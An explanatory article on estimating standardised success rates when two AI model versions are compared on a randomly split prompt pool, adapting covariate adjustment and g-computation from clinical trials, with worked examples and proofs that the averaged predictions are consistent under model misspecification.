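# Standardised success rates for comparing two model versions on a shared prompt pool

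## What success rate is being estimated when two model versions are compared?

A standardised success rate is an estimate of how often one version of an AI model succeeds at its tasks. Evaluators compute it after an experiment in which each prompt in a shared pool is randomly assigned to one of two versions. They fit a regression, called the outcome model, that predicts success from the version and from facts about each prompt, such as its subject or length. They then use the outcome model to predict one version's success on every prompt in the pool, including those assigned to the other version. The average of these predictions is that version's standardised rate.

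The method comes from randomised clinical trials, where patients correspond to prompts and treatments to model versions. By chance, one treatment sometimes gets healthier patients. Trial statisticians correct for this with covariate adjustment, which uses facts recorded about each patient before treatment, called baseline covariates. They usually apply it to the difference between treatments. Bartlett (2018), in *Covariate adjustment and estimation of mean response in randomised trials*, studied the less common practice of also reporting an adjusted average for each treatment, which corresponds to a success rate for each model version. Bartlett calls this average the marginal mean, and the calculation is also known as g-computation or standardisation.

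"The success rate of version A" can mean several quantities, and the quality of an estimate depends on which one it is meant to measure. Their values are often close, but they need different error bars, and a team that confuses them can announce an improvement that its evidence does not support.

### Notation and the two designs

The prompt pool holds n prompts, numbered i = 1 to n. The prompt features X_i are what the evaluator knows about prompt i before either version answers, such as its subject, its length or an older model's result on it. Z_i is the version that answers the prompt, A or B. Y_i is the outcome, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

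Each prompt also has two potential outcomes. Y_i^A is the result if version A answers prompt i, and Y_i^B is the result if version B does. *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* (2026) credits this framework to Neyman (1923) and Rubin (1974). The observed outcome equals the potential outcome of the version that got the prompt, so Y_i = Y_i^A when Z_i = A. Trial statisticians confusingly call this equation "consistency", a word with a more common meaning in statistics that comes up below. The equation holds only if runs do not interfere with one another. It would fail if version B's agent could find files that version A had left behind.

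In a split design, the evaluator assigns each prompt at random to one of the two versions. The evaluator therefore sees only one of the two potential outcomes for each prompt, a limitation that *Oversampling and replacement strategies in propensity score matching* describes as the fundamental problem of causal inference. In a crossed design, both versions answer every prompt, so the evaluator sees both outcomes. A version's raw rate is its share of successes among the prompts it answered.

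Doctors can rarely use a crossed design, which would show them both outcomes for the same patient. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that nobody can undo a medical treatment to take a second, independent measurement, whereas a language model can answer the same question repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. An evaluator who sees only one of the two outcomes for a prompt has often chosen to, usually because of cost.

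### Why anyone splits a pool

Agent benchmarks, in which a model works through a task over many steps, are expensive to run. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarlyEval*, collected the price of one full pass by three frontier models, as of June 2026. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues to fix, cost between $715 and $935, and SWE-bench Multimodal, with 517 tasks, cost up to $2,270. A team tuning an agent may run dozens of such passes in one development cycle. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* puts the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard at $40,000 for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks.

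If running each version on all 500 tasks costs $760, a crossed design costs $1,520 and a split design about half of that. Likewise, experts with time to grade 300 answers can cover 300 prompts in a split design but only 150 in a crossed one. However, the money for a split run over 500 tasks would also pay for both versions to attempt the same random 250, and then neither version could end up with the easier prompts.

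Live traffic leaves much less choice, because a customer has a given conversation only once. Fin's *why not just ship it* describes how the team behind this AI customer support agent tests a change. The team sends a random part of the live traffic to the changed system and keeps the rest on the current one. A conversation counts as a success if the customer confirms that Fin resolved the problem, or if no human had to step in afterwards. The success rate was around 30% when Fin launched in early 2023 and has since reached 76%, mostly through many small improvements. OpenAI reports that Intercom, Fin's maker, has used such live tests to compare whole models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

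Fin's engineers also run crossed comparisons. They replay a few thousand past conversations through both versions, which they call a backtest. They find that this needs far fewer conversations than a live test, and it doesn't expose customers to bad changes. But the customer in a replayed conversation can't react to the new answer, so the engineers still make the final comparison on live traffic split between the two versions.

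A second real case comes from GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant. In the experiments reported in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's engineers randomly assigned users, in equal proportions, to the candidate model or the production model. They held everything else constant, and most of the experiments ran for at least a week. Because they randomised users rather than individual prompts, the notation above fits only if i counts users. Prompts from the same user resemble each other, a complication that a later section covers.

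### Three targets

A language model may solve a prompt on one run and fail it on the next. Write p_i^z for the chance that version z, which can be A or B, succeeds on prompt i. The first target is the population rate, a version's expected success over the whole population from which the prompts came:

μ(z) = E(Y^z)

The pool rate is a version's expected success over exactly the n prompts in the pool:

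(1/n) Σ p_i^z

The third target comes from Qu and Luo, two trial statisticians who proposed the averaging method for trials in 2015. Suppose someone knew the true regression h(x, z), the real success rate of version z among all prompts with features x. Qu and Luo's target, as Bartlett sets it out, is the average of those true predictions at the features that happen to be in the pool:

(1/n) Σ h(X_i, z)

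An invented example shows how the three differ. A team tests version A of a coding agent on ten tasks from a large population and records whether each task is short or long. Some tasks also contain a trap that makes them harder, but nobody has recorded which ones.

| Kind of task | Share of the population | Version A's chance of success | Number in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, no trap | 25% | 1.0 | 2 |
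| Short, with trap | 25% | 0.8 | 4 |
| Long, no trap | 25% | 0.8 | 1 |
| Long, with trap | 25% | 0.2 | 3 |

The population rate is the plain average of the four chances, 70%. The pool rate is the average chance over the ten actual tasks, (2 × 1.0 + 4 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.2) / 10, or 66%. Qu and Luo's target uses only task length. Version A solves 90% of short tasks and 50% of long ones in the population, and the pool has six short tasks and four long ones, so the target is (6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 74%.

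So one version has three correct success rates. The pool happens to contain a larger share of short tasks than the population, which raises Qu and Luo's target above the population rate. It also contains more traps, which lower the pool rate below both. The example uses the true regression, so these differences don't come from regression error.

Qu and Luo's target depends on which features the team recorded. If the team had recorded none, the true prediction would be 70% for every task and the target would equal the population rate. If it had recorded the traps as well, the target would equal the pool rate, 66%. Two teams with the same version and the same ten tasks can therefore have different targets only because one recorded more features. It is hard to see why anyone deciding whether to release a model would want to know such a number for its own sake. Its appeal is technical, because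 regression analysis conventionally treats the features as constants, and that convention is correct for this target.

The same distinctions apply to the difference between two versions. *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024) uses the statistical term "population average treatment effect" for the expected difference over a target population, and "sample average treatment effect" for the difference within the sample.

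*Pro-Active Inference* (2026) splits the total error in an estimate of the population rate into two parts, the difference between the estimate and the finite pool's average and the difference between that average and the population rate. Suppose version A attempts five of the ten tasks and solves four. Its raw rate is 80%, ten points above the population rate of 70%. The pool is harder than average, so its average rate is 66%, four points below the population rate. The raw rate is 14 points above the pool's average because of which five tasks version A got and how its runs went.

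### Where the population comes from

Few benchmark builders have drawn their questions from a list of all possible questions, so the population is usually assumed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explicitly assumes that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, and that the evaluator mainly wants to measure the skill behind the questions. The score on question i is s_i = x_i + ε_i, where x_i is the model's expected score on that question (p_i^z in the notation above) and ε_i is random variation between runs, which averages zero. The quantity to estimate is μ, the mean of x over the super-population.

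The assumption lets an evaluator calculate an error bar for a score with textbook formulas. HumanEval, for example, has 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), about 4 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 42% to 58%.

Similarly, *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) assumes that a trial's patients are a random sample from a larger population, which for practical purposes is everyone who would meet the trial's admission rules. For a prompt pool, the equivalent of those rules is the rule used to choose the prompts. If a team samples prompts at random from last month's customer conversations, the population is clearly the prompts in those conversations. It is much less clear what the population is for a pool of puzzles that a few researchers thought up. A later section covers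 pools that are not random samples.

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave the two main targets official names. Its report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy (a pool rate), which is performance on a fixed benchmark, from generalized accuracy (a population rate), which is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. Keller and colleagues used results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, and they favour mixed models, a type of regression covered in a later section.

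NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares some of those models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each model, the estimates of the two accuracies look similar, but the interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for uncertainty from which questions ended up in the benchmark. As a result, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

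In Wang's example, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. A gets 50 right and B gets 52, and neither ever changes its answers. B is certainly better on these 100 questions, since a repeat would give the same result. But a fresh set of 100 questions from the same source would shift a model's score by about five questions either way, so a lead of two is very weak evidence about which model is better in general.

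Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, describes an extreme case of the same situation, a benchmark where a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The score on that fixed set has no sampling noise, so an interval built for the population is wider than it needs to be. Ye also cites Zhou and colleagues (2026), who found that in code evaluations with repeated runs, one common interval was too wide by a factor of about two for the fixed set of problems and too narrow by about the same factor for new ones.

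Researchers disagree about which success rate evaluators should estimate. Wang thinks evaluators are rarely interested in one specific set of questions, with exceptions such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems in mathematics. Ye considers a fixed set appropriate in more cases, including comparing two models on the same problems. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) deliberately estimates accuracy on a finite question bank, so it needs no assumption about where the questions came from.

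A pool rate is well defined however odd the pool, and it is enough for a claim about a published benchmark. But for a team choosing between two versions, Wang's argument is stronger, because users will send the chosen version new prompts, and a lead that exists only on the old ones won't help them. The population rate is therefore the main target from here on.

### What random assignment guarantees

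An estimate is consistent for a target if it converges to that target as the pool grows. An inconsistent estimate settles on some other number, and more data makes it look more certain without correcting the error. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if the team repeated the whole experiment. Coverage is the share of such repetitions in which the confidence interval contains the target, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

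Statisticians check coverage by simulating data for which they have set the true value. For each of four scenarios, Bartlett simulated 10,000 trials of 400 patients, with the number of medical events as the outcome. The 95% interval around the raw average contained the true population value in 94.3% to 94.7% of trials, depending on the scenario.

The choice between the three targets affects an interval's coverage but not an estimate's consistency. As a random sample of prompts grows, the pool rate and Qu and Luo's target both converge to the population rate, so an estimate that is consistent for one target is consistent for all three. But the gap between the pool and population rates and the width of the interval both shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so an interval built for the wrong target has the wrong coverage however large the pool is. Each target needs its own variance, and "repeating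 the experiment" has to be defined as either new runs on the same prompts or new runs on new prompts.

Random assignment makes the version independent of everything about the prompt, including its features, its hidden traps and both potential outcomes. In expectation, the average outcome among the prompts that version A answered is the average of Y^A among those prompts, which equals the average of Y^A over the whole population because chance alone picked them. In symbols, E(Y | Z = A) = E(Y^A | Z = A) = E(Y^A) = μ(A). The first step uses the link between observed and potential outcomes, and the second uses the randomisation. The raw rate is therefore a sound estimate of the population rate without any regression, provided the pool is a random sample. If a support team sent only its simplest tickets to the new version, the second step would fail, and collecting more tickets would not fix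 it.

The guarantee holds on average over all the assignments that chance could have produced, so the two versions may not have got equally hard prompts this time. Wang likens an unpaired comparison to comparing two students who sat different years' exams, because the one with 60% may have had the easier paper. In the pool of ten tasks above, there are 252 ways to give five tasks to each version, and in 132 of them one version gets more short tasks than the other. If version A gets four short tasks and one long one, and B gets two short and three long, two equally good versions would have expected success rates of 82% for A and 66% for B because of task length alone.

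Larger pools reduce the problem but don't remove it. If 500 tasks, half of them short, are split equally between two identical versions, the difference in success rates due to task length alone still has a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. That is enough to hide a real improvement of a point or two, or to create the appearance of one. But the team knows the length of every task, including those not given to A, and can use this information in an outcome model.

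## How does averaging a model's predictions over prompts give a success rate?

Suppose an evaluator labels 200 prompts in a pool of 400 as easy and the other 200 as hard before running anything. The evaluator then randomly splits the pool, giving 200 prompts to each version. Version A happens to get 110 easy prompts and 90 hard ones, which leaves version B with 90 easy and 110 hard.

| Kind of prompt | Number in the pool | Version A solved | Version B solved |
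|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 200 | 99 of 110 (90%) | 81 of 90 (90%) |
| Hard | 200 | 27 of 90 (30%) | 55 of 110 (50%) |
| All | 400 | 126 of 200 (63%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |

Versions A and B do equally well on easy prompts, and B is 20 points better on hard ones. Half the prompts in the pool are hard, so B's lead across the whole pool should be about ten points. B's raw success rate is only five points higher than A's because A got more of the easy prompts. About 6% of random assignments would split the easy prompts at least this unevenly.

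### From predictions to a rate

To correct for the uneven split, the evaluator can borrow a recipe from FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration's advice to companies that test medicines. Applied to prompts, it goes like this:

1. Fit the outcome model to the results of both versions.
2. Use it to predict version A's chance of success on every prompt in the pool, including the prompts that B answered.
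3. Average those predictions to get A's standardised rate.
4. Predict and average again for version B.
5. Compare the two rates, as a difference or a ratio.

When each result is a success or a failure, the outcome model is usually a logistic regression. It works with the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With difficulty as the only feature, the model is

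log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁Z + β₂X

where p is the chance of success, Z is 1 for version B and 0 for version A, and X is 1 for a hard prompt and 0 for an easy one. Converting the log odds back into a chance always gives a prediction between 0 and 1.

*The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* recommends fitting a separate regression for each version, using only the prompts that version answered. In the example, these regressions reproduce the percentages in the table, so A's predicted chance of success is 90% on every easy prompt and 30% on every hard one. A's standardised rate is (200 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.3) / 400, or 60%, and B's is (200 × 0.9 + 200 × 0.5) / 400, or 70%. The gap is ten points, twice the raw gap.

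The calculation amounts to filling in the results missing from a split design. A solved 126 of its own 200 prompts. On B's prompts, the model predicts that A would have solved 90% of the 90 easy ones and 30% of the 110 hard ones, or 114 prompts. The total is 240 out of 400, which is 60% again.

A single regression for both versions, with the formula above, gives 60.3% and 70.3%. This model assumes that switching to B multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on easy and hard prompts. That assumption is false here, and the model wrongly predicts 88% instead of 90% for A on easy prompts, but the averages barely change, for reasons explained in the next section. Liu and Xi (2023), in *Covariate adjustment and estimation of difference in proportions in randomized clinical trials*, chose the single regression for small trials because models with more coefficients usually need more data.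 With only a few features, 200 prompts per version are enough to fit each version separately, which lets B's advantage vary between kinds of prompt.

With one yes-or-no feature, a regression is unnecessary because reweighting the percentages in the table gives the same answer. But suppose the evaluator also knows each prompt's subject (one of ten), its length (in four bands) and whether an older model solved it. That makes 80 kinds of prompt, with an average of five prompts in each and two or three per version, so the percentages for each kind would be mostly noise. A regression reduces this noise by assuming that the features combine in a simple way, for instance that length has the same effect on the log odds in every subject.

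The comparison comes after the averaging because the average of the ratios usually differs from the ratio of the averages. B's success rate is equal to A's on easy prompts and 1.67 times A's on hard ones. Those ratios average 1.33, but B solves only 70/60, or 1.17, times as many prompts over the whole pool. The order doesn't matter for differences, since the average of 0 and 20 points is 10 points, the same as the difference between the overall rates.

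The correction can also shrink a gap. Bartlett reanalysed a trial of the asthma drug benralizumab that measured the rate of asthma exacerbations. The raw rates were 1.54 on placebo and 0.65 for patients who got the drug every eight weeks. After adjustment for region, exacerbations in the previous year and use of oral steroids, they were 1.46 and 0.71, so the drug's apparent benefit fell from 0.88 to 0.75. A different outcome model, Poisson regression, gave 1.49 and 0.68. The choice of model changed the rates, but only slightly compared with the uncertainty in a trial of this size.

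### Why the average estimates the population rate

Three steps connect version A's population rate to the regression:

μ(A) = E(Y^A) = E{E(Y^A | X)} = E{E(Y | X, Z = A)}

The first step is the definition of the population rate. The second step uses the law of total expectation, under which an overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by group size. For example, if half of all prompts are easy, and A solves 90% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones, it solves 60% overall. The third step relies on random assignment, which makes A's results on the easy prompts it got a fair guide to its results on all easy prompts.

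The last expression contains two unknowns. The evaluator doesn't know A's true success rate for each set of features, so the fitted regression stands in for it. Nor does the evaluator know how common each set of features is in the population, so the pool stands in for that. These two substitutions turn the expression into the standardised rate:

μ̂(A) = (1/n) Σ h(X_i, A, β̂)

Here h is the outcome model's prediction and β̂ stands for its fitted coefficients. The sum runs over all n prompts because B's prompts also give information about the population, even though A never answered them. The confidence interval has to allow for the uncertainty from using fitted coefficients in place of the true ones and from using a sample of prompts in place of the population.

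### Predicting for the average prompt

Many statistics programs offer a similar-looking number, but they average the features first and then make one prediction for a prompt with those average features. *Estimation of Group Means in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2019) describes the "least squares means" in the widely used statistical packages SAS and R as predictions of this kind.

In the example, hard prompts have X = 1 and easy ones X = 0, so the average is 0.5 and the program makes a prediction for a prompt that is half hard. With separate logistic fits, the predictions are 66% for A and 75% for B, instead of 60% and 70%. They differ because logistic regression is linear in the log odds, not in the probability. A's odds of success are 9 on easy prompts and 3/7 on hard ones. The midpoint on the log scale is odds of √(9 × 3/7), or about 1.96, which corresponds to a 66% chance. Linear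 regression would not have this discrepancy, because its prediction at the average X equals the average of its predictions.

The average prompt may be one that can't exist. In this pool it would be half hard, and in a pool with several subjects it might be 30% chemistry and 70% law. Bartlett makes the same objection about patients, who can't belong partly to several regions at once. A prompt of average length could exist, but a prediction for it would still describe one prompt and not the success rate over all of them. A bigger pool doesn't help, because the prediction for the average prompt converges to a different number from the population rate. An evaluator using unfamiliar software should therefore check whether it averages the predictions or makes one prediction for the average prompt. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (Morris, Walker and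 colleagues, 2021) names Stata's margins command and R's stdReg package as tools that implement standardisation.

### Why the logistic coefficient is not the difference in success rates

The regression output also includes β₁, the coefficient for the version, which compares the versions' odds of success rather than their success rates. In the single regression for the 400 prompts, β₁ is 0.62, so B's odds of success are e^0.62, or about 1.85, times A's for prompts of the same difficulty. This doesn't mean that B's success rate is 62 points higher, or that B solves 85% more prompts. The difference in points depends on A's success rate. An odds ratio of 1.85 would raise a rate of 50% to 65%, but a rate of 95% only to about 97%.

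The odds ratio between the two standardised rates is (0.7 / 0.3) / (0.6 / 0.4), or 1.56, which also differs from 1.85. This mismatch arises because odds ratios are non-collapsible, which means that the odds ratio for a whole group can differ from the odds ratio in its parts even when all the parts have the same one. The uneven split is not the cause, since an even split with the same success percentages would also give a coefficient of about 0.62.

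Morris and colleagues illustrate it with an invented trial. The table uses their numbers, with prompts in place of patients.

| Kind of prompt | Version A | Version B | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 9 |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 9 |
| Half easy, half hard | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 5.4 |

The odds ratio is 9 for easy prompts and 9 for hard ones, but only 5.4 when the two are pooled. If three quarters of the prompts were easy, the pooled ratio would be 6. The difference in success rates is 40 points in every case.

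Freedman (2008), in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression*, gives a short proof that the odds ratio always shrinks in this way. Suppose version A solves prompt i with chance q_i, and switching to B multiplies the odds by λ, where λ is greater than 1. B's chance is then

p_i = λq_i / (1 + (λ − 1)q_i)

Plotted against q, this curve bends downwards, so if the prompts differ in difficulty, the average of points on the curve lies below it. B's average success rate is therefore lower than it would be if every prompt had A's average chance, and the overall odds ratio is smaller than λ. In the table, A averages 30%. Multiplying the odds at that rate by 9 would give B 79%, but B averages 70%.

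Freedman also simulated 1,000 experiments with 5,000 subjects each. The true difference in log odds between the two groups was 0.939. Estimates from averaged predictions had a mean of 0.937, while the logistic coefficient had a mean of 1.134. When Freedman used a feature that predicted the outcomes better, the coefficient moved much further from the true difference, rising to around 3 while the true difference stayed near 1.

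This makes coefficients awkward to compare between teams. Two teams that include different features in their regressions estimate different odds ratios, and more data won't make their estimates agree. Their standardised rates still estimate the same quantity, the population rate.

A single coefficient also assumes that B's advantage, in log odds, is the same on every kind of prompt. Steingrimsson, Hanley and Rosenblum (2017), in *Improving precision by adjusting for prognostic baseline variables in randomized trials*, consider the coefficient uninterpretable when this assumption is false. In the 400-prompt example, the odds ratio is 1 on easy prompts and 2.33 on hard ones, but the coefficient implies 1.85 for both.

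Steingrimsson and colleagues computed all three numbers for a stroke trial with 491 patients. The treatment raised survival at 180 days by 11 percentage points in the raw rates and by 10 after standardisation. The logistic coefficient was 0.68, which would mean little to a patient or a hospital, unlike the two survival differences.

Morris and colleagues stress that non-collapsibility is not a bias, because one odds ratio compares treatments among similar patients and the other compares them across a whole population. Someone who sends a model only hard prompts needs a comparison for hard prompts, which the outcome model gives directly as 30% against 50%. These percentages are easier to use than an odds ratio. For a team choosing one version for all its users, the standardised rates are the better summary.

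### How the method reached drug regulators

Standardisation is much older than logistic regression. *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* traces it to an 1844 work by Neison. Demographers use standardisation to compare death rates between populations with different age structures.

In *Analysis of covariance and standardization as instances of prediction*, Lane and Nelder (1982) connected this tradition with regression. They described two ways to summarise a fitted model: predicting at a fixed value of a feature, or averaging predictions over a distribution of values. They noted that the two agree in classical linear models. Freedman (2008) proposed averaged predictions as a replacement for the logistic coefficient in randomised experiments, but still advised researchers to compare the raw rates before modelling, and to investigate if the model changed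 the conclusion. This is good advice for evaluators too, since in the 400-prompt example the table by difficulty shows at once why the gap doubled.

In 2015, Qu and Luo recommended averaging a model's predictions rather than predicting at the mean covariate values. Bartlett showed in 2018 that their error bars were too narrow for the population rate, and worked out when the estimate remains valid even if the outcome model is wrong. Steingrimsson and colleagues wrote in 2017 that such estimators were rarely used in trials despite their advantages, and Morris and colleagues found that standardisation was still rare in 2021.

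The FDA's first draft guidance on covariate adjustment, from April 2019, covered only continuous outcomes such as blood pressure. The revised draft, *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (FDA, 2021), added recommendations for nonlinear models such as logistic regression. In the final version of May 2023, the agency sets out the method above and calls it reliable. The guidance isn't binding, and the agency still accepts unadjusted analyses, but it asks companies to specify the whole procedure before anyone sees comparative results. Evaluators should do the same, because someone who tries several outcome models and reports the one with the largest gap can present noise as an improvement.

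The remaining technical disagreement is mostly about error bars. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) reviews six forms of g-computation, and such methods differ mainly in how they estimate the variance.

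## When is the standardised rate right even though the fitted model is wrong?

Every outcome model is wrong to some degree, because nobody knows exactly how a prompt's features relate to a version's success. But if prompts are assigned to versions purely at random, the standardised rate still converges to the population rate for one common family of regressions, which includes ordinary logistic regression.

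Suppose a very large pool has half easy and half hard prompts, with the same true success rates as in the 400-prompt example. As before, the evaluator fits a single logistic regression without an interaction term, which would let B's advantage in log odds depend on difficulty. The regression gets all four success rates wrong.

| Version and kind of prompt | True success rate | Fitted success rate |
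|---|---|---|
| A, easy | 90% | 87.3% |
| A, hard | 30% | 32.7% |
| B, easy | 90% | 92.7% |
| B, hard | 50% | 47.3% |
| A, whole pool | 60% | 60% |
| B, whole pool | 70% | 70% |

The fitted rate for A is 2.7 points too low on easy prompts and 2.7 points too high on hard ones, so the average is correct. B's errors have the opposite signs and also cancel, and neither result is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

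### Why the errors cancel

Statistical software usually fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, which means finding the coefficients that make the observed results most probable. Write η_i for the log odds of success on prompt i, so that η_i = β₀ + β₁Z_i + β₂X_i, with Z_i = 1 for version B and 0 for version A. The logarithm of the probability of all the results is

ℓ(β) = Σ {Y_i η_i − log(1 + exp(η_i))}

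A small increase in η_i changes prompt i's term at the rate Y_i − p_i, where p_i is the predicted chance of success. This rate is simply the prediction error. At the maximum, the slope of ℓ with respect to each coefficient is zero, which gives three equations:

- for β₀: Σ (Y_i − p̂_i) = 0
- for β₁: Σ Z_i (Y_i − p̂_i) = 0
- for β₂: Σ X_i (Y_i − p̂_i) = 0

Z_i is 1 only on B's prompts, so the second equation makes B's errors sum to zero. Subtracting it from the first shows that A's errors sum to zero too. Each version's average prediction on its own prompts therefore equals its raw rate, exactly and in every dataset. In the 400-prompt example, the single regression predicts a success rate of 87.6% on A's 110 easy prompts and 32.9% on its 90 hard ones. These predictions add up to 126 successes, the number A actually had.

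The rest of the proof concerns large pools. As the pool grows, the fitted coefficients settle on some limit β̃. Since the model is wrong, β̃ isn't the truth about anything, only the best fit that this kind of model can achieve. In the limit, the equation for A's errors becomes

0 = E[1(Z = A){Y − h(X, A, β̃)}]

= P(Z = A) × [E(Y | Z = A) − E{h(X, A, β̃) | Z = A}]

= P(Z = A) × [μ(A) − E{h(X, A, β̃)}]

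Here 1(Z = A) equals 1 on A's prompts and 0 on the others. The second line rewrites the expression as A's share of the prompts times the average error on them. The third line uses random assignment twice. Random assignment makes E(Y | Z = A) equal to μ(A), as shown earlier, and gives A's prompts the same distribution of features as the population. A's share isn't zero, so the square bracket must be zero, which means E{h(X, A, β̃)} = μ(A). The standardised rate averages the predictions over the pool, so it converges to E{h(X, A, β̃)} and therefore to the population rate μ(A).

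The proof doesn't assume that success depends on the features in the way the model specifies, and it doesn't use the equation for β₂. A useless or badly measured feature can make the estimate less precise but not inconsistent.

In a finite pool the errors don't quite cancel, which is why the single regression gave 60.3% for A in the last section instead of 60%. Its errors cancel over A's own prompts, 110 easy and 90 hard, but the standardised rate averages over 200 easy and 200 hard. The leftover error shrinks in larger pools, as random assignment evens out the mix of prompts between the two versions. Freedman proved that in the limiting case, where the features have exactly the same distribution among both versions' prompts, the standardised rate equals the raw rate.

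### Who proved it, and for which models

Freedman proved the result for logistic regression in 2008, and mentions that Lim had conjectured it in 1999. Rosenblum and van der Laan (2010), in *Simple, Efficient Estimators of Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials*, showed that such estimates are unbiased in large samples even when the model is "arbitrarily misspecified". The short derivation above follows Bartlett, who extended the argument to any number of treatment groups.

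The result holds for generalised linear models with a canonical link, because maximum likelihood then produces the same error equations as above. A link function converts an average outcome to the scale on which the features' effects add up. The canonical link is the logit for success or failure, the logarithm for counts, and no conversion for normally distributed outcomes. The result also requires either a model with an intercept and a version indicator, or a separate regression with an intercept for each version.

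Even ordinary linear regression on outcomes coded 0 and 1 gives the right standardised rates. In the very large pool it would predict 85% and 35% for A, and 95% and 45% for B, which again average to 60% and 70%. With more features it might predict a success rate above 100% for some prompts, but the average would still be right.

Guo and Basse (2020), in *The Generalized Oaxaca-Blinder Estimator*, call the key property "prediction unbiasedness", meaning that the average prediction on the prompts used for fitting equals the average outcome on those prompts. They note that survey statisticians have long known the argument and call the property calibration. *No-harm calibration for generalized Oaxaca-Blinder estimators* (2020) notes that, under this property, the result is the same whether an evaluator keeps a version's actual results and predicts only the missing ones or replaces every result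 with a prediction.

The proofs by Freedman and by Guo and Basse treat the subjects as a fixed group and rely only on random assignment, so the result also applies to the pool rate. For a pool of hand-picked puzzles, the standardised rate is still a sound estimate of how well each version does on those puzzles, even if nobody can say what population they represent.

Ye, Bannick and colleagues (2023) checked the result by simulation in *Robust Variance Estimation for Covariate-Adjusted Unconditional Treatment Effect in Randomized Clinical Trials*. In one scenario, the true relation between the feature and the log odds was slightly curved, and steeper in one treatment group than in the other. They fitted a logistic regression that assumed the same straight line in both groups. The true difference in success rates was 44.67 percentage points. Over 10,000 simulated trials, the estimates averaged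 44.69 points with 200 patients and 44.63 with 500.

Suppose the outcome is the number of failed tool calls in each task, and the evaluator fits a Poisson regression without interactions. The predicted count for B is then e^β₁ times the predicted count for A on every task, so the ratio of the two averages is also e^β₁. Rosenblum and van der Laan proved that e^β₁ estimates the overall ratio between the groups even when the model is wrong, which is not true of the logistic coefficient.

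### Only the average is protected

The fitted percentages for easy prompts are 87.3% for A and 92.7% for B. A team that read them as results would conclude that B is more than five points better than A on easy prompts, when the two are equally good. The proof does not apply to predictions for part of the pool, or to averages over a different mix of prompts, which a later section covers.

An evaluator who wants success rates by difficulty should include the interaction between version and difficulty or fit each version separately. The errors then sum to zero at each level of difficulty within each version, so the fitted percentages match the observed ones. But the same problem remains for any feature left out of the model.

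### What breaks the guarantee

The next table shows what the logistic regression without an interaction gives when one condition fails. The probit row uses a probit link instead of the logit. All figures are for a very large pool with true rates of 60% and 70%.

| Situation | Standardised rate for A | Standardised rate for B |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Probit link | 60.2% | 69.6% |
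| B gets 90% of the easy prompts and 50% of the hard ones | 57.1% | 69.7% |
| Half of the results on hard prompts are lost | 61.1% | 68.9% |

A correct outcome model would give the right standardised rates in every row. In this example, fitting each version separately produces such a model, because it reproduces the true percentages for easy and hard prompts and so gives 60% and 70% in every row. With real features, however, nobody knows whether the model is correct.

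**Other links.** Probit regression is similar to logistic regression but uses the normal distribution to turn a score into a probability. Its maximum likelihood equations multiply each error by a weight that depends on the prediction, so the weighted errors sum to zero but the unweighted errors generally don't. Freedman expected averaged probit predictions to be inconsistent for this reason and confirmed it numerically, though the bias was small. The bias is also small in the table, but a non-canonical model for counts was clearly biased in one of Bartlett's simulations, covered in the next section. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Score Test in G-computation for Covariate Adjustment*, restrict their method to canonical links because the unweighted errors don't generally sum to zero with other links.

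Ridge regression and similar methods pull coefficients towards zero to limit overfitting. If the penalty applies to the version's coefficient, the second error equation becomes Σ Z_i (Y_i − p̂_i) = λβ̂₁, where λ is the penalty strength. With λ = 1 and a coefficient of about 0.6, B's errors sum to about 0.6 successes. Over 200 prompts, this lowers B's average prediction by about 0.3 points, and raises A's by the same amount if the intercept is unpenalised. The effect of a fixed penalty this small becomes negligible as the pool grows, but a strong penalty could hide most of a real improvement. Scikit-learn's logistic regression needs particular care because it applies a penalty by default. The simplest solution is to penalise only the prompt features, or to fit each version separately with an unpenalised intercept.

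Flexible learners such as random forests and boosted trees generally have no equation that forces each version's errors to sum to zero. Even when the errors do sum to zero, the standardised rate can be wrong. For example, a learner could memorise A's result on every prompt A answered and predict success on all the others. Its errors on the prompts A answered would all be zero, but if A's true rate is 60% and A answered half the pool, the standardised rate would be (60% + 100%) / 2, or 80%.

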